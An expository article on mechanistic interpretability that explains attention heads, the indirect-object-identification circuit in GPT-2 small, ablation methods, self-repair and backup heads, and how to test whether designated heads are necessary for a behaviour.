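# Training a language model so that a behaviour depends on chosen attention heads

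## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers find the heads that seem to produce a behaviour, remove them, and check whether the behaviour goes away. Often it doesn't, because other parts of the model can also produce it. A small number of recent studies address this by training the model so that a chosen behaviour depends on a few known heads. Most of the direct evidence comes from preprints on small models and short-answer tasks.

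### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 124 million parameters.

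No layer overwrites the vectors it receives. Each head and each MLP computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If $x_l$ is the stream on entering layer $l$, $h_{l,j}$ the output of head $j$ in that layer and $m_l$ the output of the MLP, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_j h_{l,j}(x_l) + m_l .$$

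At the end of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A vector that an early head adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence one in layer 9. Each component that reads the stream receives only the total. If two heads add the same vector, either can replace the other, which is one reason removing a head may change little.

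A head reads the stream by multiplying it by learned matrices. At every position $j$, it computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. To write at position $i$, it takes a weighted average of the values at that position and earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream. The weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, come from comparing a query vector at position $i$ with a key vector at position $j$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and in what form. In GPT-2 small, the value vectors have only 64 entries, so a single head handles only a small part of the stream.

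### Indirect object identification and the logit difference

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Under softmax, a logit difference of $d$ makes the correct name $e^d$ times as probable as the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for a prompt at that average. The model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. It gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, since other words can also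 follow "to", and the logit difference ignores those.

Accuracy would be a less sensitive measure here. An ablation that cut the difference on a prompt from 3.56 to 1 would leave "Mary" ahead of "John", so accuracy would not change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives the same warning about metrics near their ceiling.

### Circuits and edges

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. To define one, researchers draw the model as a graph. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) divides the model into writers, which add to the residual stream, and readers, which take input from it. In GPT-2 small, the writers are the token embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and the readers are the attention input and MLP input of each layer, plus the final logits. An edge links each writer to every later reader,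 which gives 2,041 edges. The number depends on how finely the model is divided. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of the same network with about 32,000 edges, in which each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Its search algorithm kept 68 of them for a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

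Several different circuits may perform the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models of the open Pythia family, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different edges but worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a list of heads specifies a circuit less precisely than a list of edges.

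### Three ways to ablate a head

Attention patterns alone do not show which heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers drastically changed the patterns without changing the predictions. Ablation gives causal evidence. Researchers replace a component's output with something else, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the change.

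Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but zero is not a neutral value, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the current prompt's deviation from that average, whereas zero ablation removes the average as well. The choice of reference set therefore determines which information is removed. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts of the same form with three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

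Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation, inserts the value that the component takes on a matched prompt with a different answer. For the running example a suitable match ends in "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". In Senthil Kumar's notation, the input to a reader $r$ is

$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde a_w \right],$$

where $a_w$ is the output of writer $w$ on the original prompt, $\tilde a_w$ its output on the matched prompt, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 for an edge left intact and 0 for an ablated one. The inserted values are ones that the model really produces. With zeros, a drop in performance may only mean that the later layers received an input unlike any they met in training. Interchange has a peculiarity of its own, though. A head that copies names does not fall silent under it but pushes for "John", so the logit difference can go well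 below zero.

Researchers disagree about which form of ablation to prefer, partly for practical reasons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, though it acknowledges that the value is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, kept zero ablation because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads: mean-ablating either of two quite different sets lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Besides choosing a replacement value, researchers have to decide whether to ablate nodes or edges, at all token positions or a few, and inside the circuit or outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared several well-known circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

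A programming mistake can also make an ablation invalid. The model's code usually joins the results $r_i$ of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Each number in the layer's output then mixes contributions from every head, so zeroing a block of those numbers does not remove any one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task. The two sets of head effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

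### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to identify 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which they sorted into seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero. The last column gives the position in the running example where the heads act.

| Role | Heads | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and", after the first "John" |
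| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" |

The early heads detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. The previous-token and induction heads obtain the same information in two steps. A previous-token head writes at "and" that the token before it was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" uses this to find "and". In other texts, induction heads continue repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them as heads that raise the probability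 of B after a text of the form A B … A. In IOI, their output instead acts as a pointer to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the result to the end of the prompt. At the final "to", they attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, so that these heads attend less to "John". They transmit which name occurred twice and where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal alone lowered it only to 1.77.

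The three primary name movers then copy the answer. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of single names through each head's value and output matrices. For each of the three heads, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The eight backup name movers contribute little until researchers ablate the primary ones.

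With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The MLPs stayed in place, so this figure covers only the heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The circuit's size of 26 heads is also not the only defensible one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) applied interchange ablation to heads at the last token and used a different criterion. The smallest set that met this criterion in GPT-2 small has three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads, and no pair of heads came near the threshold.

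### Retraining, and what it is for

The following sections move from studying a trained model to changing it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learn a correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

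Retraining can damage a model in ways that a single task score misses, and researchers often track this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

Here $P$ is usually the original model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the altered model's. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability. If the original gave "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the altered model gave each 0.5, it would be about 0.37. Unlike the logit difference, it captures a shift of probability to any token, and a training procedure can minimise it directly.

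Ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise the use of more heads, so there is no reason to expect it to concentrate a behaviour in fewer of them. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. The average logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. The heads in the published circuit performed their original functions more strongly, and additional heads began performing the same functions. For example, head 10.10, a backup name mover, became a regular one.

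The methods that follow penalise the model for using other routes or remove those routes. If training had left GPT-2 small able to answer IOI prompts only through heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, their attention patterns would show which name the model was about to copy, and removing the three heads would remove the ability. Neither can be assumed of the model OpenAI released, because it can also reach "Mary" by routes that bypass those heads.

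## Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the three primary name movers from GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers compensated for much of the loss, which they counted among their most surprising findings. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation on IOI prompts where the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. Ablating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together lowered it only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was sustaining the logit difference, they ablated the primary heads again while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

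Self-repair is the general name for this kind of recovery without retraining. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it through the direct effect (DE), which is the amount a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If no later component reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect did. Self-repair is the discrepancy:

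$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same phenomenon in a larger model and a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every prompt and layer, they computed the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts, and recorded how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, even though ablation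 should lower it by at least that much because it can also disrupt later layers.

To locate the difference, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading token, which the researchers call erasure, and after an ablation these layers lowered it less. Together, the attention and MLP reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where both were strongest. On average, repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

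When earlier layers of this model were ablated, later attention layers accounted for much of the compensation. At layer 23, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, but nearly all of that compensation came from MLPs reducing their suppression. The experiment ablated whole layers, so it can't show whether one head or many took over.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused backup heads. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks with backups. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still repaired itself. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still strengthen the tendency. It is unclear what else would produce backups, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally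 break a component, so a network with backups learns better, but they did not test this.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement on single heads and ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ran most models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the size of the effect and the damage from ablation. These results don't support a general rule such as "late heads recover 70%".

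Part of the repair comes from a step that most circuit analyses ignore. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a close variant) divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the length of the vector. A head that promotes the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The new factor $S'$ is smaller, and everything that remains gets larger:

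$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A small change in the factor can make up for more than half of a head's lost contribution. If the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

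Pythia models allow a clean test of repair by normalisation, because their attention heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer. Only normalisation follows a head in the last layer, so any repair after ablating that head must come from normalisation. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as only a rough indication, because calculating it required capping extreme values on individual tokens.

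The other mechanism they traced, anti-erasure, explains the behaviour of the late MLPs in Chinchilla. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to this head subtracts $0.7x$, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit drops by only $0.3x$, although the head's direct effect was $x$. The remaining $0.7x$ counts as self-repair.

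A few neurons account for a large share of self-repair on any given token. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases examined, a single one made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons involved vary with the prompt, so it would be hard to stop self-repair by deleting a fixed list of them. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

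### Parallel, dormant and opposing heads

The same small drop after an ablation can have different causes. In the invented example below, head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and head B is the only other head that affects it. Researchers then remove head A. The example ignores normalisation.

| Role of head B | B's contribution before | B's contribution after | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Self-repair |
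|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dormant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposing | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

If a parallel head always does the same job as A and doesn't react to the ablation, the model still gives the right answer, but Rushing and Nanda's formula counts no self-repair. The formula counts substantial self-repair when there is an opposing head, even though the model has lost the answer entirely. In that case, the ablation looks mild only because A's net contribution was small to begin with.

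When training forces a behaviour through designated heads, measured self-repair is therefore a poor guide to whether an alternative pathway exists. Parallel and dormant heads provide such a pathway, but an opposing head that stops opposing does not, because another component still has to supply the answer. Normalisation doesn't provide one either, because it multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor and can't change which token ranks first. Real circuits mix these cases. In IOI, the backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and the negative name movers also suppress the correct name less once the primary name movers are ablated.

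### Redundant induction heads

Parallel heads can form in very small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and no dropout. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise them and had to look back at the earlier examples, as induction heads do. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree.

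Ablating any one of these heads had almost no effect, except that removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time and ablated the other seven. Head 3 alone reached 98%, and the other seven together did about as well. The heads add their outputs, and any large enough part of the sum puts the right label first, so ablating one head at a time can make them all seem unimportant.

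The first layer was also redundant. Three heads there acted as previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. Singh and colleagues describe the wiring between the two layers as many-to-many, so choosing one head in each layer would leave several other routes through them.

The task did not require this redundancy. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different one of the eight second-layer heads as the only one active in that layer. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, though somewhat later than the full model. They infer that a network uses spare heads to learn faster. The result is encouraging for attempts to confine a behaviour to a few heads, but it comes from a synthetic task and from training with the restriction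 in place from the start. Fine-tuning an existing language model has to undo redundancy that has already formed.

### Finding dormant heads

A perfectly dormant head is harder to find than a parallel one. Keeping a parallel head alone reveals what it can do, whereas ablating a dormant head in the intact model changes nothing, exactly as ablating an irrelevant head would. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate twice: once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set. For a candidate head $u$ and primary set $\mathcal{S}$, the score is

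$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $\mathcal{S}$ is already ablated. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. An equal shift of every logit counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head scores high if it matters more once $\mathcal{S}$ is ablated, and zero if it matters equally in both conditions, however important it is.

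Gong and colleagues took the three primary name movers as $\mathcal{S}$ and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They measured the ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best score computed in the intact model. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was only 0.557, so other heads were mixed in with the eight backups and the list still needs checking by hand.

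Two controls make it unlikely that the method only detects general disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depth to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. Conditioning on the 16 closest matches gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. They also fixed the normalisation factors at their original values during ablation, which raised the method's score to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, so in IOI the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found adds noise to the ranking but doesn't create the backups.

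The reference list may be incomplete. Freezing the method's top eight heads at their original outputs after removing the primary heads reduced the logit difference by 0.90, more than the 0.57 for the eight documented backups. Wang and colleagues also identified those eight backups with a similar procedure, ablating the name movers and looking for heads that responded. The evidence is weaker beyond IOI. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on other prompts and sets of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

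A head that is dormant on one kind of prompt can be active on another. Rushing and Nanda observed the IOI backup heads moving names on general text with no ablation. The backups also began moving names when they received the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and outputs a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Ablating the earliest head would also remove this signal, so a later head would do the job. They mention counterexamples, such as previous-token and induction heads, which in their experience don't seem to be repaired.

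### Repair as a fixed response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation follow the same rule before and after it, and that the ablation only changes their input. If they are right, damage doesn't switch backups on. An ordinary ablation can't test their claim because it compares only two states, so they varied the disturbance gradually.

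The models' task was to judge statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the models' total preference for the right verdict. The experiment varied the activation of these core neurons and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict at each dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, a neuron has its normal activation. At $\lambda = -1$, it has its activation from the paired statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint of the two, which carries no information about the verdict.

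A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Most of the components followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 components downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning their contribution rose as the core signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1, opposing the verdict, to +3.9 as the dose decreased.

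On this account, the amount of repair a study reports depends partly on its choice of ablation. Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose that varies by prompt and may lie far outside the natural range. Mean ablation comes close to $\lambda = 0$ on average but can be far from it on individual prompts. Resample ablation gives a dose that depends on the prompt that supplied the replacement. Some of the measured repair may therefore reflect the intervention rather than the model, a concern that Rushing and Nanda had also raised about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their experiments, but swapping one neuron's value need not reduce the residual stream's norm as deleting a head often does.

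They also applied the method to IOI. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes, and they conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. With $\text{own}_r = 1.7$ and $\gamma_r = -1.1$, for example, a head contributes 0.6 normally and 1.7 at dose zero, so it supports "Mary" throughout, and more strongly once the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues measured values close to these for the backups by a different method. They also saw the backups' response grow in steps as they removed more of the primary heads, which fits a graded response better than a switch.

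The linear account thus explains backup heads differently, but a model that still reaches the answer through other heads has an alternative pathway, whether those heads became active in response to the ablation or followed a fixed rule all along. The critique applies more strongly to estimates of how much repair occurs, which may not carry over from one kind of ablation to another. The evidence for the critique comes mainly from one task at one answer position, and from components chosen because their output weights visibly favour or suppress words for truth and falsity.

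### A behaviour without a compact backup

Not every behaviour has a backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between people and things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest set of edges that recovered at least 85% of this contrast. When they removed those edges and searched the remaining ones, the best replacement circuit recovered at most 0.04% of the contrast. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement recovered at most 5.6%.

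Punzo and colleagues note that their search could miss redundancy spread over very many edges, or a backup that appears only with different data or a different measure. The location of the cut also matters. The highest-ranked connections included the one from the input to the first MLP, on which much of the later computation relies. Backup heads in later layers would fail along with the main circuit if they needed the same input. In IOI, the primary name movers are close to the output, so removing them leaves the earlier detection of the repeated name intact. The backup name movers can use that result and only have to copy the name.

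## What it means for a head to be necessary

A head can perform a task without being necessary for it, as with the strongest induction head in the small transformer that Singh and colleagues trained. Before training a model to depend on designated heads, researchers need to define dependence and specify how to test for it in a redundant network.

### Three definitions

Let $H$ be the set of heads under study and $D$ the designated heads within it. Let $Y(A)$ be the model's average score on the task after researchers ablate the heads in $A$. Then $Y(\varnothing)$ is the intact model's score and $Y(H)$ is the score with every head in $H$ ablated. Sufficiency and necessity are

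$$\text{Suf}(D) = \frac{Y(H \setminus D) - Y(H)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(H)}, \qquad \text{Nec}(D) = \frac{Y(\varnothing) - Y(D)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(H)} .$$

Sufficiency is 1 if the designated heads alone reproduce the intact model's score, and necessity is 1 if removing them does as much damage as removing all of $H$. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls these measures faithfulness and kill, and computes both with interchange ablation. The individual necessity of a head $h$ in $D$, $\text{Nec}(\{h\})$, measures the damage from ablating that head while the other designated heads stay intact. All three are matters of degree, so calling a head "necessary" assumes a threshold.

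None of the three properties implies another, as the invented cases below show. In each case the model either succeeds or fails, and the first column gives the condition for success.

| Condition for success | Designated heads | Sufficient | Necessary | Each head individually necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B works | A | yes | no | no |
| A or B works | A, B | yes | yes | no |
| A and B both work | A | no | yes | yes |
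| C works, and A and B cancel out | A, B | no | no | yes |

As an example of the last case, suppose C adds 1 to the logit of "Mary", A adds 2 to "John" and subtracts 2 from "Tom", and B adds 2 to "Tom" and subtracts 2 from "John". The outputs of A and B cancel, so "Mary" wins. Removing A alone puts "Tom" ahead and removing B alone puts "John" ahead, but removing both leaves "Mary" ahead. Damage from removing heads one at a time therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the group.

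The formulas also give $H$ itself a perfect score for sufficiency and necessity, so the size of the set has to be a separate requirement. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits it tested, those that researchers had hard-coded into a model matched this ideal.

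### OR-like and AND-like arrangements

In an OR-like arrangement, the model needs only one of two heads to produce the behaviour. Ablating either head alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the behaviour, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects. In an AND-like arrangement, the model needs both heads. Ablating either one removes the behaviour as completely as ablating both, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

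Restoring a single head to a fully ablated model gives the opposite pattern. The behaviour returns if the head belongs to an OR-like pair, but not if it belongs to an AND-like pair. A search that ablates single heads in the intact model will therefore miss OR-like pairs, and one that restores single heads will miss AND-like pairs.

The choice of score can also change how heads seem to be arranged. In the previous section's invented example, the two parallel heads each add 2 to the logit difference, so their effects on that score add up. When the score is accuracy, the same pair looks OR-like, because the answer stays correct until both heads are removed.

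A primary head with a backup is an asymmetric OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in the IOI circuit, where ablating the backup name movers scored 0.74 and ablating the primary ones only 0.14. They then pinned later components at their values from the intact run to stop them reacting to the ablation. This reversed the order, with the primary heads scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60 when averaged over different choices of pinned components. The pinned score measures how much the primary heads contribute when nothing compensates for their loss. It doesn't show that the model needs them, and the necessity formula doesn't pin any components.

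Real circuits combine both arrangements. An induction circuit needs a previous-token head and an induction head, which is AND-like, but Singh and colleagues found several interchangeable heads at each step. In an idealised version with three previous-token heads and eight induction heads, one head from each group would be sufficient. The smallest necessary set would be the three previous-token heads, which are not sufficient on their own. A sufficient set must contain a complete route from the input to the answer, while removing a necessary set must block every route. To make the designated heads both sufficient and necessary, training must ensure that they form a complete route and that every other route passes through at least one of them.

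### A case with four heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 51 million parameters and 128 heads on short children's stories. Some training texts included a secret codeword, one of 512 words, followed by filler and then a question asking for the codeword. Xu tracked how many directions each head's output spanned across such prompts. A head scores about 1 if its output is nearly the same vector every time, and higher if its output varies with the codeword. The scores of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to above 20 while the model learned the task. All four attended to the codeword's first appearance much more than the other heads in that layer did.

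Xu then ablated these heads at step 4,000 of training. The last column shows the value of the necessity formula for these accuracies, where $H$ is the set of 16 heads in the first layer.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.02 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.05 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.10 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.97 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 0.847 | −0.01 |
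| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 1 |

The set is clearly necessary, but no single head in it is close to necessary. The losses from the four single ablations add up to 0.366, roughly half of the 0.692 lost in the joint ablation. This suggests an OR-like arrangement, though not a pure one, since the model lost a quarter of the prompts when head 15 alone was removed. Someone ablating one head at a time would have judged head 15 moderately important and dismissed head 3. The set also became more necessary during training. Its necessity by the same formula was 0.69 at step 800, when the model already answered 98% of the prompts. At step 10,000, ablating the four heads lowered accuracy from 0.995 to 0.173.

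Xu concludes from the single ablations that none of the four heads is sufficient on its own. Single ablations can't show this, because testing whether a head is sufficient requires keeping that head and ablating the other three.

The same training procedure can produce a different arrangement. In a model that Xu trained from another random seed, accuracy was 0.526. Ablating four heads in the last two layers lowered it to 0.273, and ablating the same four first-layer heads as in the original model lowered it to 0.251. Xu suggests that both groups do the same retrieval, but if either could replace the other, removing one should have lowered accuracy only slightly. The result fits better with the groups performing two steps in sequence or each contributing part of the retrieval. Ablating both groups together would help to distinguish these possibilities, since accuracy would stay near 0.25 if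 the steps are sequential and fall much lower if the contributions are partial.

### Testing a set of heads

A drop in score after ablating a head is weak evidence on its own that the head is necessary, because a coding error or an unsuitable score can create or hide a drop. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang studied these problems in GPT-2 small using a copying task. The model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth.

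The ablation has to remove the head's values before the output matrix mixes all the heads in the layer. Huang found the mistake described in the first section, which is to intervene after the mixing, in existing code. It was just as damaging in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the head effects measured with and without the mistake had a correlation of 0.001 and again had no top-five head in common. An automatic test can catch the mistake by checking that the intervention changes only the chosen head's values.

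The score must also have room to fall. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the copying prompts and none of the addition problems used for comparison. Accuracy therefore can't show further damage to addition, and it is near its maximum on copying. The log-probability of the correct answer averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition, and it can fall further on both.

Xu reports that a group of three to six induction heads is necessary in every model tested. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which solved only 1.0% to 4.8% of the copying prompts before any ablation, so even a drop to zero is a small change.

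Choosing the heads with the largest effects out of 144 tends to select heads whose measured effects were inflated by chance, so the final measurement needs fresh prompts. Huang selected five heads on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. No control set had as large an average drop as the selected heads.

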